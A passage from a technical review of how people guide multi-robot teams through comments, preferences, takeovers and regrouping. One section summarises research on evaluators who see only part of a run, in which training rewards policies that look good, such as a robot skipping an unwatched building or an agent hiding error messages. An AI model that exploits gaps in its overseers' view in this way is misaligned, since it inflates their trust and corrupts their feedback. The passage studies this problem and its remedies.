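If the chef stands at (1, 1) and the onion is at (4, 5), the distance is 5 and the reward is −5. A step to (2, 1) raises the reward to −4.47. The other two chefs' rewards don't change, so the comment has resolved the credit assignment. But the formula captures only part of the comment. The reward is highest when the chef reaches the onion, and the formula doesn't reward taking the onion to the chopping board, so the other rewards have to encourage that.

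The sorting step can also give a sensible instruction to the wrong chef if the agents' labels are mixed up. In the paper's formula, the red chef is Agent 1, but the published prompt describes agent 1 as green and agent 2 as rose, and its answer format starts counting at agent 0.

Each chef trains on a weighted sum of all the rewards in its pool, which starts with the original task reward. When the pool reaches M rewards, the newest gets a starting weight of 1/M. The system multiplies the weight of each older reward m by α^(M−m), where α is below 1, so the oldest fade fastest, and then rescales all the weights to add up to 1. For example, if α = 0.9, the first comment's reward starts at 0.5 and the original reward drops from 1 to 0.9. Rescaling changes these weights to 0.36 and 0.64, respectively. The chefs then train again. If their score on the original task has risen, the system raises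 the weight of the comment's reward by a fixed amount. Otherwise, it lowers the weight by the same amount, but never below zero. With steps of 0.1, the weight in this example would become 0.46 or 0.26.

This check protects the team from bad advice, but it also limits what an operator can teach. A comment keeps its weight only if it improves a score that the designers already defined. If the operator wanted the red chef to stay out of a slippery corner, and the detour delayed the salad, the system would treat the comment as bad advice. M3HF is therefore much better suited to improving performance on a known task than to teaching limits or priorities that the task reward leaves out. The check also uses the whole team's score, so when one comment changes the rewards of two chefs, a useful change for one can hide a harmful change for the other.

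Wang and colleagues tested three kitchen layouts with two recipes each, using three random seeds. M3HF learned faster and finished with higher returns than three standard methods in all six combinations. The comments came from people, though the paper does not state how many. The most detailed results are for a three-ingredient salad in a divided kitchen, where the full method had an average return of 102.7. The return fell to 68.7 without the weight adjustment, and to 45.3 when the comments were also left unsorted. Giving feedback only once, at the start, produced 43.1, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from responding to the chefs' current mistakes.

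In another comparison on the same task, M3HF scored 164.8 after 400 training iterations. IPPO, the algorithm it builds on, trains each robot's policy separately and scored 19.2 after 400 iterations and 27.4 after 1,000. The best of three hand-written bonus rewards reached 94.9 after 1,000. M3HF's two scores, 102.7 and 164.8, may differ because one is an average over training, so it is safer to compare methods within each experiment than across them.

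To test poor feedback, the researchers simulated an observer who wrongly reported at each pause that the chefs had completed the task and had nothing to improve. The team finished only slightly below plain IPPO. This test is mild, because false praise contains no instructions that could mislead a chef. A confident order to send two chefs to the same chopping board would be a harder test. Wang and colleagues also prove that, if training converges and the system measures changes in the score accurately, bad comments can lower performance by no more than a fixed amount, however many there are. The bound still allows a large loss, because it contains the factor 2/(1 − γ), which is 200 for the discount factor of 0.99 used in the experiments.

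They also replaced the person with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model that can process video. Its comments were vague, such as advice to improve coordination, and helped little. This result may not hold for newer models. In simulated five-a-side football, M3HF with human comments did better than the standard methods on most measures, including win rate.

### Judging the robots one by one

Free comments need a language model to interpret them. *Human Implicit Preference-Based Policy Fine-tuning* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses simpler feedback, a label of "good" or "poor" for each robot in a run. The robots are five simulated unmanned surface vessels that defend an island against five faster intruders. Their existing policy stops the intruders in 85 per cent of runs, and the feedback is meant to change how they do it.

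Each pair of one good and one poor vessel becomes a Bradley–Terry comparison, using the vessels' individual rewards in place of the team's returns. If the evaluator marks two of the five vessels as poor, the run yields 3 × 2 = 6 comparisons. If the evaluator marks all the vessels the same, it yields none. Fine-tuning then maximises the original return plus λ times the learned rewards, where λ sets the weight of the feedback.

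Kim and colleagues tried three rules for good behaviour. They trained reward models on labels for the whole team and on labels for individual vessels, but used only the individual-vessel labels for fine-tuning.

| Rule | Reward model's accuracy, team labels | Reward model's accuracy, vessel labels | Rule satisfied, before and after | Island defended, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay inside a circle | 99.9% | 99.9% | 67.7%, 72.4% | 85.3%, 84.7% |
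| Avoid risky crossings | 80.6% | 99.3% | 38.6%, 45.0% | 85.3%, 89.5% |
| One vessel per intruder | 84.0% | 94.7% | 51.6%, 59.9% | 85.3%, 88.7% |

Labels for individual vessels helped with the two rules about how vessels relate to one another, but a label for the team was enough for the circle rule. Even a nearly perfect reward model changed behaviour only modestly, and the fine-tuned vessels still satisfied the crossing rule less than half the time. Raising λ was not an easy solution, because at 25 or more the team stopped defending the island altogether. No policy was trained on team labels for comparison, so the experiment does not show how much individual labels improved the vessels' behaviour.

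A script written by ChatGPT, not a person, judged these runs by applying each rule to the logs, and the same script later measured whether the vessels satisfied the rule. Each reward model used 10,000 runs, which would take a person about 28 hours to label at ten seconds per run. Accuracy stayed at 91 per cent or higher when up to 10 per cent of the labels were flipped at random, but people's mistakes are less random. An operator might, for example, keep overlooking the vessel at the edge of the screen.

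*Speaking the Language of Teamwork* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to compare the situation before and after each step from each robot's point of view. If robot 1 made a good move and robot 2 a bad one, the step counts as progress for robot 1 and a setback for robot 2, whereas a single ranking for the team would not separate the two. The prompt also tells the language model to assume that teammates will act as well as possible. In one simulated task, two robots each have to press a switch to open a door, and without this assumption a robot could earn rewards for covering for an idle partner. The assumption makes sense in training but would be a poor guide in a mission where a teammate has broken down.

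Comparing robots with one another, as in the vessel study, works only if they do similar jobs. Mu, Luan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference* that it means little when one robot explores and another guards a doorway. In their method, MAGPIE, each robot has its own teacher, who compares two stretches of team behaviour and picks the one in which that robot contributed more. Each robot also has its own reward model, and the team trains on the sum of the rewards from these models.

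This works only if a teacher never approves a change that hurts the team. Suppose robot 1 takes a shortcut that gains it 1 point but blocks robot 2, which loses 3. If the first teacher looks only at robot 1, it will approve a change that lowers the team's total by 2 points. Mu and colleagues assume that such cases don't occur, and during training they penalize reward models that give a teacher's preferred run the lower team total. Removing the penalty made little difference in their tests, because the teachers' rules already accounted for teamwork.

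Under these assumptions, they prove that training on accurately learned rewards leads to a Nash equilibrium, which here means that no robot can improve the team's return by changing its policy alone. This is weaker than finding the best policy. For example, two robots that must leave a building by the same door might earn the team 5 points if both go north, 10 if both go south and nothing if they split up. Going north together is an equilibrium because the return drops to zero if one robot switches alone, but the team earns only half of what it could.

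In three small simulated games and a simulated three-stage phone factory, MAGPIE did about as well as a standard method trained on the true reward. It also did better than a single reward model for the whole team, but that comparison gave MAGPIE an advantage because the single model received a random label whenever the individual preferences conflicted. The random labels were meant to imitate an overloaded human judge, but a real operator might still know which run was better overall.

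All the teachers in the study were simple rules written for each role. A single operator would have to act as each teacher in turn. The study used 300 comparisons per robot in each feedback session, so an operator with three robots would have to make 900. Judging each robot individually therefore solves the credit problem but takes a lot of the operator's time.

### Learning without a separate reward model

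The methods so far first learn a reward and then train a policy on it, so errors in the reward carry over into the policy. *O-MAPL* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2025) combines the two steps. It is offline, meaning it learns from a fixed set of recordings and the preferences between them, without the robots trying anything new.

It relies on the fact that a value function contains the reward. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, so one can turn the equation round:

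r(s, **a**) = Q(s, **a**) − γ E[V(s′)]

V(s′) is the value of the next state, and E is the average over the states that might come next. If an action has a value of 10, the next state has an average value of 8 and γ is 0.9, the reward must be 10 − 0.9 × 8 = 2.8. O-MAPL replaces the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula with the right-hand side of the equation above, then adjusts Q directly to fit the preferences.

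The policy chooses each action with probability proportional to μ(**a** | s) exp(Q(s, **a**)/τ), where Q is the action's value, μ is how often the action appears in the recordings, and τ controls how strongly the policy favours higher values. With τ = 1, a policy choosing between two equally common actions with values of 2 and 1 would pick the higher-valued one 73 per cent of the time. Including μ keeps the robots close to behaviour in the recordings.

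For a team, Bui and colleagues build the joint value as a linear combination of one value function per robot, so that each robot can act on its own part. They chose this form because a more flexible network tends to overfit small data sets and is less stable to optimise. Their method, O-MAPL, outperformed earlier methods on simulated StarCraft battles and simulated bodies whose parts act as separate agents. The preferences used for training came from rules and a language model, with no human evaluators.

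Leaving out the reward model removes one source of error, but the preferences are still about the whole team. A linear combination can fit the 0.88 in the earlier example equally well whether it credits robot 1 or robot 2, so the learner has to use the recordings to determine which is right.

### Which runs to compare

Changing one robot at a time distinguishes the two explanations in the table, which the original comparison could not do. Suppose the operator compares two runs in which only robot 1's behavior differs, and each robot's contribution does not depend on what the other does. If the first explanation is correct, robot 1's return is 5 in one run and 1 in the other, and the operator should prefer the run with the higher return with probability 0.98. If the second is correct, robot 1's return is 2 in both runs, and the operator should choose at random.

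With one agent, recordings that cover the best policy well are enough to learn it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that with several agents, recordings of an equilibrium alone are not enough to find one, because they do not show what happens when an agent departs from it. Recordings that also cover every departure by a single agent are sufficient.

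This requires far less than covering every joint action. Three robots with five moves each have 125 joint actions, but only 1 + 3 × 4 = 13 of them are either the intended action or differ from it in one robot's move. For ten robots, the count is 41 out of nearly 9.8 million.

The proof covers games in which each player may have its own reward. A team with a shared reward is an easier case, since one can in principle treat it as a single robot that chooses joint actions, so the impossibility result doesn't carry over directly. The experiments are more relevant here, because most of them used cooperative tasks. In a two-player version of Overcooked, Zhang, Wang and colleagues kept the amount of data the same and changed what was in it:

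| Recordings in the data set | Average return |
|---|---|
| Expert teams only | 3.4 |
| Three quarters expert, one quarter random | 35.3 |
| Half expert, one quarter with one weaker player, one quarter random | 221.8 |
| Equal parts expert, one weaker player, all weaker, random | 238.9 |

Training on expert recordings alone failed almost completely. When every run is good, comparisons contain little information about what makes a run good, and the reward model can learn to reward irrelevant habits that the experts share. Adding runs with one weaker player helped most, but the benefit depends on the task. In a game where agents spread out to cover landmarks, all four data sets gave similar results. In a chase that required precise movement, the share of expert data mattered more than variety. The experiments simulated preferences from the runs' true returns, so they tested what the data must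 contain but did not measure how well people compare such runs.

Despite good coverage, the learned reward was not safe to maximise without limits. The researchers penalised actions that were rare in the recordings, because the reward model's predictions for them are unreliable. Without this penalty, the Overcooked team scored 0 even with the most varied data. The researchers also discouraged sudden jumps in the predicted reward from one step to the next. A preference constrains only a run's total reward, so the model might otherwise assign all of it to one moment.

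The data must cover two things, as *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) explains in its study of preference data that someone has tampered with. It must show how the robots' actions change the world, which ordinary offline learning also needs, and it must include pairs of runs whose differences reveal the reward. A large archive of near-identical missions could meet the first requirement but not the second. A robot's bad runs can help supply the needed differences, although behaviour cloning gains nothing from them.

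### When the operator sees only part of the run

Everything above assumes that the operator knows what happened in the runs, but operators often don't when several robots work in different places. Even in M3HF's football test, the person typically saw a 60-second clip of a four-and-a-half-minute match.

Lang and colleagues analyse an evaluator who sees only some of what occurred, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers the run with the higher expected return under that belief. Standard preference learning doesn't account for this belief, so it learns how good a run looks to the evaluator and trains the policy to produce runs that look good.

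Suppose that robot 3 in the search mission skips a building that no camera covers, and the run's true return is 4. The operator doesn't notice and believes there is a 75 per cent chance that the robot searched the building, which would have made the return 8. The operator therefore expects a return of 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 4 = 7. In a second run, the robot stops at a locked door in full view, and the return is 5. The operator prefers the first run with probability 0.88, whereas someone who saw everything would prefer it with probability only 0.27. Over many such comparisons, training will favour skipping buildings that no camera covers.

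Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the evaluator overestimates the policy's performance by more than they would overestimate the best policy's. The robots need not intend to deceive, because training reinforces whatever earns approval. Lang and colleagues also describe overjustification, in which the policy sacrifices real performance to correct an impression that is too low. For example, a search robot might keep driving back into camera range to show that it is working, and so search less. They prove that if the same events always produce the same view, a policy that seems best to the evaluator but is not must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both.

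The size of the problem depends on the operator's beliefs. An operator who had caught robots skipping hidden buildings before might put the chance of a proper search at 25 per cent. That operator would value the first run at 5, the same as the second, and so have no preference, which is still wrong but less so than preferring the worse run.

The evidence consists of proofs and small experiments with a single software agent, such as one that hides error messages while installing a program. The mechanism should also apply to robot teams, though that work did not test them. In a team it adds a credit problem, because the operator can praise or blame the robots in view for what happened out of sight.

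One remedy is to include the operator's belief in the model. If the model specified that the operator could not see the building and assumed a 75 per cent chance of a search, the learning system could interpret the preference correctly. Lang and colleagues show that this sometimes recovers the true return up to a constant, but in other cases the feedback fits several different returns, and choosing the wrong one can lead to very poor decisions. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes a belief as a list of how strongly the evaluator thinks each relevant feature was present, such as whether a robot hand actually grasped a ball or only appeared to. The ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs, across everything they might observe, vary enough to distinguish all the combinations of features that can occur. The model of the evaluator need not be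 exact if it is flexible enough to include the true beliefs. The theory does not explain how to find such a model for a busy operator with several video feeds.

Another remedy, proposed in *RLHS* (2025), is to collect feedback after the evaluator has seen the consequences, since people are less uncertain about outcomes they have experienced than about those they have to predict. A search operator could compare runs after the mission, with a map of every building the robots entered. The operator needs the map because consequences do not always reveal an omission. If the robots skipped a building that was empty, the mission would end just as well, and only their logs would show that no robot had entered it.

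## Taking over robots in a fleet and learning from the takeovers

An operator can also take control of a struggling robot while the robots are working, get it out of difficulty and hand it back. Companies such as Amazon, Waymo and Zoox already rely on remote staff to help their robots this way. Each takeover produces a recording of what a person did in a situation the policy handled badly, data that behaviour cloning usually lacks. Most research on learning from takeovers concerns single robots or fleets rather than cooperating teams.

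### Deciding which robot gets help

Suppose that N robots share M supervisors, with M much smaller than N. At every step, the system has to choose an allocation, which assigns each supervisor to at most one robot and each robot to at most one supervisor. Hoque and colleagues set out this problem in 2022 for robots that learn as they work. Learning complicates the scheduling because helping one robot changes the policy that all of them share, and so changes which robots will need help later.

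Their method, Fleet-DAgger, repeats the following loop:

1. Score each robot's need for help, using its current state and the current policy. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if a supervisor is free.
2. Keep each busy supervisor in place for a minimum time, and for longer if the robot's score stays high. This prevents constant switching.
3. Send the free supervisors to the highest-scoring robots that have no help.
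4. Add the states those robots meet, and the supervisors' actions in them, to a single data set.
5. Update the shared policy by supervised learning on all the human data so far.

Hoque and colleagues' own scoring rule, C.U.R., ranks stuck robots that need a physical reset first, then uncertain robots, then robots at risk of getting stuck. For continuous movements, it measures uncertainty by how much the predicted next action varies across several networks, each trained on a different sample of the data. A separate critic estimates the risk. Early in training, the rule leaves stuck robots idle, because a poor policy would soon get them stuck again and a reset produces no driving data to learn from.

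To compare allocation rules, the researchers defined the return on human effort as the average over runs of

(M/N) × (total reward of the fleet) / (1 + total human time)

Human time counts every step that any supervisor spends driving or resetting a robot, and the 1 prevents division by zero. In an invented example with 100 robots and 10 supervisors, the fleet completes 500 tasks under one rule using 20 units of human time, a return of 0.1 × 500/21 ≈ 2.4. Under another rule, it completes 600 tasks using 50 units, a return of about 1.2. The first rule scores higher even though the fleet completes fewer tasks. That ranking may suit a warehouse, but the operator of a search mission would probably choose the second rule.

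The main experiment simulated 100 robots and 10 supervisors for 10,000 steps on each of three tasks. The supervisors were policies trained by reinforcement learning, not people. C.U.R. achieved the highest return on human effort on every task, by a factor of up to 8.8 over the alternatives. The researchers then ran the learned policies for another 10,000 steps with resets but no takeovers, and counted the successes:

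| Task | Extra demonstrations, no takeovers | Takeovers at random | Takeovers by C.U.R. | Supervisor's own policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 0 | 746 | 771 | 894 |
| Four-legged walking | 33 | 207 | 257 | 293 |
| Turning a cube in a robot hand | 70 | 7,360 | 6,033 | 21,609 |

The policies in the first column learned from extra demonstrations that took as much supervisor time as C.U.R.'s takeovers, but they performed far worse. This is strong evidence that data collected when the robots are having difficulty is more useful than further demonstrations. The evidence for choosing carefully among the robots is weaker. Random allocation used about the same amount of human time, and its policy was nearly as good at two-legged walking and better at turning the cube. C.U.R. kept more robots working during training, but its choice of robots did not always make the takeovers more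 useful for learning.

Adding supervisors had diminishing returns. On the walking tasks, 25 supervisors achieved about as much as 50, and 10 gave the best return on effort. A lone supervisor spent the whole time resetting robots because they fell over faster than one person could set them upright.

Hoque and colleagues also ran a trial with four real robot arms, each pushing a cube to a target, while two of them supervised remotely. C.U.R. again did best, but only by a small margin over three runs. One likely reason for the small margin is that people choose inconsistently between equally good pushes. With only four possible pushes, C.U.R. measured uncertainty by how evenly a single network spread its probabilities over them. When the network learned that two pushes were equally likely, C.U.R. could send help to a robot that didn't need it.

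### Supervisors with different habits

Inconsistent choices also damage the policy itself. If one supervisor always steers left around an obstacle and another steers right, a policy that minimises squared error will learn the average, which is to drive straight into it. In *IIFL*, Datta, Hoque and colleagues (2023) avoid this by training an energy function E(s, a), which is low for actions that fit the recordings and high for others. The policy is

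π(a | s) = exp(−E(s, a)) / Z(s)

where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Left and right can both have low energy while straight ahead has high energy. The robot searches for a low-energy action and so commits to one side.

This policy needs a different measure of uncertainty, because two well-trained networks could pick opposite sides of the obstacle and appear to disagree. Datta and colleagues train two energy functions and compare all the probabilities they assign, using a quantity called the Jeffreys divergence:

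D(s) = mean₁[E₂(s, a) − E₁(s, a)] + mean₂[E₁(s, a) − E₂(s, a)]

mean₁ averages over actions drawn from the first policy, and mean₂ over actions drawn from the second. If both policies have learned that left and right are equally good, D is near zero whichever side each chooses. In unfamiliar states the two functions tend to differ, and D rises. The formula doesn't contain Z, which is very hard to compute.

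The experiment used four real arms to test the method. The arms had to push a cube around a central obstacle. When both routes were equally long, one of the two supervisors always chose the clockwise route and the other the anticlockwise route. The table gives averages over three runs of 150 steps each.

| Method | Successes | Physical resets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloning, no takeovers | 2.0 | 51.0 |
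| Ordinary cloning with takeovers | 7.0 | 47.3 |
| Energy function, no takeovers | 20.3 | 35.3 |
| Energy function with takeovers | 36.3 | 37.0 |

The return on human effort was 0.71 with the energy function and 0.13 with ordinary cloning. Takeovers helped both kinds of policy, but switching from cloning to the energy function made a bigger difference. Takeovers didn't reduce the number of resets for the energy-based policy. The method is slow because choosing an action takes 82 times as much computation as with an ordinary network.

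Datta and colleagues assume that every supervisor acts nearly optimally, so their method handles differences in supervisors' styles but not their mistakes. In a team, it also wouldn't break ties between equally good plans, so two robots carrying a stretcher could still choose opposite sides of an obstacle.

### Takeovers in a fleet of up to 96 robots

Recent work has moved from four arms to much larger real fleets. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, Chao Yu, Shu'ang Yu and colleagues (2026) trained fleets of up to 96 two-armed robots on five tabletop tasks: arranging flowers, folding a T-shirt, charging a phone, assembling a stool and packing a phone with its accessories. For each task, the robots shared one policy, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements.

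In training, the policy first copied human demonstrations, then learned from takeovers, and finally from the robots' own successful runs. The researchers tested each policy 120 times, on two robots that had contributed no training data.

In the takeover stage, operators watched the robots and decided for themselves when to step in, whereas in Fleet-DAgger the software decides. The system then filtered the recordings in several ways:

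- It kept only runs that ended in success.
- The policy plans 30 actions at a time, about one second of movement, so the system used only stretches of 30 actions that came entirely from the operator.
- It dropped the first few stretches of each takeover, because people may hesitate or jerk the controls when they take over.
- In each training batch, it ignored the examples that the policy fitted worst if their error exceeded a cutoff.

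A three-second takeover contains 90 actions, which make 61 overlapping stretches of 30, or 51 if the filter drops the first ten. A takeover shorter than a second would normally contribute nothing, even if it was useful at the time. The last filter also risks removing good corrections, because a correction that differs sharply from the robot's usual behavior will fit the policy badly. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a large error doesn't prove the human action was wrong.

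Takeovers raised the policy's average success rate across the five tasks from 36.3 to 81.0 per cent, about the same rate as people achieved when they drove the robots through the whole task.

With the same collection time per robot, success levelled off on phone charging and phone packing as the fleet grew, and it fell on stool assembly. Yu and colleagues suggest that the operators may have had too many robots to watch, though the data also changed as the fleet grew. Learning from takeovers on a single robot sometimes produced a worse policy than learning from demonstrations alone, perhaps because the policy adapted too closely to one robot and one operator.

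The last stage trained on no new human actions, and operators only marked each run as a success or a failure and reset the scene. The policy learned to copy the robots' successful runs, with extra training on the parts that resembled the seconds before a failure. The average success rate rose to 97.3 per cent, and the rate for phone packing rose from 79.2 to 98.3 per cent with 96 robots.

The last stage started from policies that had already learned from takeovers, so this is not a direct comparison between takeovers and the robots' own experience. The last stage also needed a large fleet. With only eight robots, it made the policies for stool assembly and phone packing worse. Operators still had a lot of work, since they had to judge the outcomes and reset the scenes, and the 96 robots completed 9,834 runs in one working day.

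### How to interpret a takeover

All the methods so far treat the operator's actions during a takeover as actions to copy, but those actions can be interpreted in other ways. Suppose a search robot is heading for a damaged wall, and the operator takes over and steers it left into an alley. The operator might mean that left was the correct direction. They might mean only that the robot should not have approached the wall, in which case any direction away from it would have done. Or they might have been worried, perhaps without good reason, and steered left because it was easiest.

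Each interpretation leads to a different update. Behaviour cloning makes a left turn more likely. A method called RLIF gives a negative reward to what the robot did just before the takeover, but does not reward turning left. If the operator was merely worried, the takeover is weak evidence that something in this situation needs attention, and the robot should explore the alternatives.

In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) studied how people take over from a robot. Eight operators experienced in remote control each supervised a simulated robot arm as it learned three tasks. To judge the operators' actions, the researchers trained a reference policy for each task and an estimate V(s) of how promising each state was.

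The robot's latest action was about as good just before a takeover as at other times, so people weren't reacting to single mistakes. They tended to take over when V had stopped rising or had begun to fall over the previous several steps. A simple model based on this pattern assigns a higher probability to a takeover when V(s_t) − V(s_{t−k}) falls below a threshold. On new data, the model identified 61 per cent of takeover moments, but only 17.5 per cent of the takeovers it predicted were correct, compared with 8.4 per cent for random guessing. Stalled progress therefore influences when people step in, but it doesn't explain most of their timing.

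The corrections were often poor. The researchers divided the number of steps needed to reach the goal after the person's action by the number needed after the best action. The ideal ratio is 1, but it averaged 3.16 for takeovers and 1.91 for ordinary demonstrations. In 30 per cent of takeovers, the robot ended up further from success than when the person stepped in. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 52 to 70 per cent of corrections, depending on the participant.

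The policy the robot finally learned also reached the goal in a different way from people, for example by grasping an object from the other side. Copying people closely would have pulled the robot towards their solution, which was no better.

The reference values came from a learned model, which could assign too low a value to a good human strategy that was rare in its training data. The participants could move the arm and work the gripper but could not rotate the hand, and they often took over in awkward positions. They might have made better corrections with better controls. Even so, every participant's takeovers were less efficient than the demonstrations.

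Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore use takeovers mainly to suggest where the robot should explore. Their method, Q-OIL, adds a bonus b to the reward for every action the person takes, and trains two critics towards these targets:

Q_task(s, a) → r + γ Q_task(s′, a′)

Q_bonus(s, a) → r + b + γ Q_task(s′, a′)

The policy learns from the second critic, which includes the bonus. Both critics use Q_task to estimate the value of what follows an action, so the bonus doesn't raise the value of earlier actions. With a single critic, b = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the bonus for the person's first action could add 0.45 to the value of the robot's mistake just before the takeover, and bonuses for later actions would add more. Training would then reinforce the behaviour that made the person step in. As takeovers become rarer, fewer training examples carry the bonus, and the policy learns mainly from the ordinary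 task reward. The policy is also trained to copy the person's actions, but with a small weight.

On a real robot arm with one supervisor and three tasks, Q-OIL had success rates 10 to 50 per cent higher than the alternatives and needed almost 30 per cent less human effort. When a two-armed robot had to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack, Q-OIL succeeded in half of 30 trials. A method that combined copying with ordinary reinforcement learning never completed the task, although its supervisor had taken over 36 times, compared with 17 for Q-OIL.

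Singh, Caniot and colleagues (2026), in *When, Where, and What to Correct*, tested copying more directly on a single real robot. They left its original policy unchanged and trained a small correction to add to its movements. In eight to ten runs per task, a person adjusted the robot's movements when necessary. One version of the correction copied these adjustments. The other, called ARC, used them to determine when the robot should correct itself and which combinations of joint movements it should try, but used reinforcement learning to choose the correction. The table shows successes out of 12.

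| Task | Original policy | Copied corrections | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking trays | 7 | 3 | 12 |
| Inserting a marker into a groove | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Stacking cups | 2 | 3 | 8 |

Copying made the robot worse at stacking trays than it was with its original policy. Over all three tasks, copying succeeded in 11 of 36 trials, compared with 12 for the original policy and 27 for ARC. When each task's 12 trials are considered separately, the difference between copying and ARC is clear only for the trays (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.0003, compared with 0.68 for the marker and 0.10 for the cups).

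The comparison was also uneven. ARC practised on its own with a task reward, which the copying version did not have, and it searched only two or three combinations of joint movements, while the copying version could move all seven joints freely. Singh and colleagues later restricted a copying version to the same combinations. Its corrections still differed from ARC's and were typically almost four times as large, but the researchers did not measure its success rate.

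ARC used the timing of a person's corrections to learn when to act, by training a detector to recognise the five steps before each correction. In ten new runs without a person, the detector switched on every time. A detector trained on the moments during a correction never switched on, because the person had already changed the situation. Even so, the first detector caught only 17 of 36 corrections on the marker task in data it had not trained on. It also learns one operator's habits, and a more cautious operator would step in at different moments.

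### Handing over and handing back automatically

A person watching dozens of robots is unlikely to notice every stall, so the software may have to decide when to request help. It must also decide when to resume control. *AutoIntervene*, a system for a two-armed robot, uses separate rules for these two decisions (Tang and Zhi, 2026).

The system keeps a memory of camera views and the actions that followed them in the policy's training data. Before the robot carries out its next short sequence of actions, the system finds similar views in the memory and compares the proposed actions with the recorded ones. It accepts the proposal if

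s ≥ θₛ and r ≤ θᵣ

where s is how closely the views match and r is how far the proposed actions differ from the recorded ones. Both scores use the worst match, so a good view from one camera can't hide a bad view from another, and a sensible plan for one arm can't hide a strange plan for the other. The thresholds θₛ and θᵣ come from the range of scores on successful demonstrations kept out of training.

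The robot hands control to the operator after several of the policy's proposals in a row are rejected. While the operator drives, the policy keeps making proposals in the background, and the robot takes back control after several in a row are accepted, so one odd camera image can't trigger a switch in either direction.

While the policy is in control, the system compares the policy's proposed actions only with recordings from around the same stage of the task, because similar views at different stages can require different actions. During a takeover, it searches the whole memory, since the operator may have completed part of the task or undone it. The system then adds the operator's actions from successful runs to the training data, retrains the policy by behaviour cloning, and sets new thresholds.

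On real two-armed tasks, Tang and Zhi found that this led to higher success after retraining, and less time under operator control, than letting the operator decide when to step in. But the rules test whether the robot's behaviour is familiar, not whether it is what the operator wants. A search robot that drives smoothly to area A would pass the test even if the operator had just decided that area C mattered more.

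Automatic requests also change what a takeover reveals. The timing of a takeover is evidence of what the operator thought of the robot's behaviour only if the operator chose to step in. If the software called them, the timing reflects the software's thresholds, and only what the operator does next is evidence of what they want. Penalising the robot's previous actions as if the operator had objected to them would then be a mistake. A lack of intervention is similarly hard to interpret if the operator was busy with another robot.

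### What cooperation would change

Q-OIL, ARC and AutoIntervene worked with single robots, and the fleet studies used robots that did not depend on one another. The R2BC hardware trial included short takeovers in a real team, but these only freed stuck robots and did not change the policy.

In a team, a robot's need for help depends on how its difficulty affects the other robots. Suppose robot 1 is stuck in an empty corner, while robot 2 hesitates in a doorway and robot 3 waits behind it. C.U.R. would send the operator to robot 1 because it puts stuck robots first, but helping robot 2 would get two robots moving. A scoring rule for teams would have to estimate how much each takeover helps the whole team, which is again a credit assignment problem.

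The same problem affects what the robot learns from a takeover. If the operator backs robot 2 out of the doorway because robot 3 urgently needs to get through, the recording shows robot 2 retreating from an open door. Unless robot 2 can observe robot 3, it may learn to avoid doorways. A method that penalises a robot's actions before a takeover would penalise robot 2 even though it had done nothing wrong. Robot 3 might even have caused the stall that prompted the takeover, and the operator might have moved robot 2 only because it was easier to move.

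Handing back control is also harder. While the operator drives one robot, its teammates keep working, so the robot's earlier plan may no longer fit. A robot that was holding one end of a beam cannot safely resume just because its own camera view looks familiar. The system would also have to check the other robots' positions, and it would find fewer matching past situations with each robot it added to the comparison.

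## Redirecting a trained team during a mission

Takeovers, comments and preferences change a team's policy over many runs, but an operator may need different behaviour within seconds mid-mission, for example because a witness has just reported seeing the missing person in area C. There is no time to retrain, so the policy's parameters θ stay fixed. The operator can still change which robots work together, replace some of the robots' actions, or change an input that the policy learned to follow in training. In each case the operator states the change explicitly, so the robots don't have to infer an unstated goal.

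### Regrouping the robots

*HARP* lets a person divide a trained team into new groups. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested the method in StarCraft II, a strategy game whose battles between small armies researchers use to study cooperation. Each unit in the trained army stands in for one robot.

No person takes part in training. The algorithm learns its own groupings by estimating how much each robot contributes to its group's value and moving robots with below-average contributions to the next group. If three robots have contributions of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the average is 0.33, so the third robot moves.

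To judge a grouping that a person proposes, HARP needs a critic that can compare groupings fairly. An ordinary central critic receives the robots' states joined into one long list. Listing robot 2 before robot 1 describes the same situation but can produce a different value, so a proposal might score well only because of the order in which the software listed the robots. HARP's critic is permutation-invariant, which means that this order makes no difference. It treats the team as a graph, with links between all robots in the same group and none between groups. Each layer of the critic computes

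h′ = σ((A + I) h W)

where h holds the features of each robot, A has a 1 wherever two robots share a group, I adds each robot's own features, W contains learned weights and σ is a fixed non-linear function. Suppose three robots have a single feature each, with values of 2, 5 and 4. If robots 1 and 2 form a group and robot 3 works alone, (A + I)h gives 7, 7 and 4, and the sum of 7 is the same whichever of the two comes first. If robot 2 joins robot 3 instead, the result is 2, 9 and 9. The critic therefore responds to who works with whom. A final layer turns these features into a value for each group.

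HARP requests help when the robots' value estimates become unusually uneven. It measures this with

V = α Σ_g mean_{i in g}(Qᵢ − Q̄_g)² + β mean_g(Q_g − Q̄)²

The first term is the spread of values within each group and the second is the spread between groups, with α and β as their weights. HARP requests help when V exceeds the highest of ten stored values. Because this threshold is relative, a team whose V stays at the same high level would never request help. If V only fluctuated at random, the newest of 11 values would be the highest about 9 per cent of the time, and HARP would request help that often for no good reason. V also doesn't reveal a mistake that all the robots share. If the search robots all assigned similar values to going to area A, V would be low even if the operator wanted them in area C.

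When a request arrives, the person sees the units' relative positions and health and proposes a grouping and a set of actions. The critic compares the value of the proposed grouping with that of the current grouping, so the person gets feedback and can try again. The table shows the percentage of battles won by the same trained team with and without help.

| Map | Own units against enemy units | Without help | With help |
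|---|---|---|---|
| 8m | 8 against 8 | 96.0 | 100 |
| MMM | 10 against 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 5 against 6 | 65.6 | 100 |
| 8m_vs_9m | 8 against 9 | 90.6 | 100 |
| MMM2 | 10 against 12 | 93.7 | 100 |
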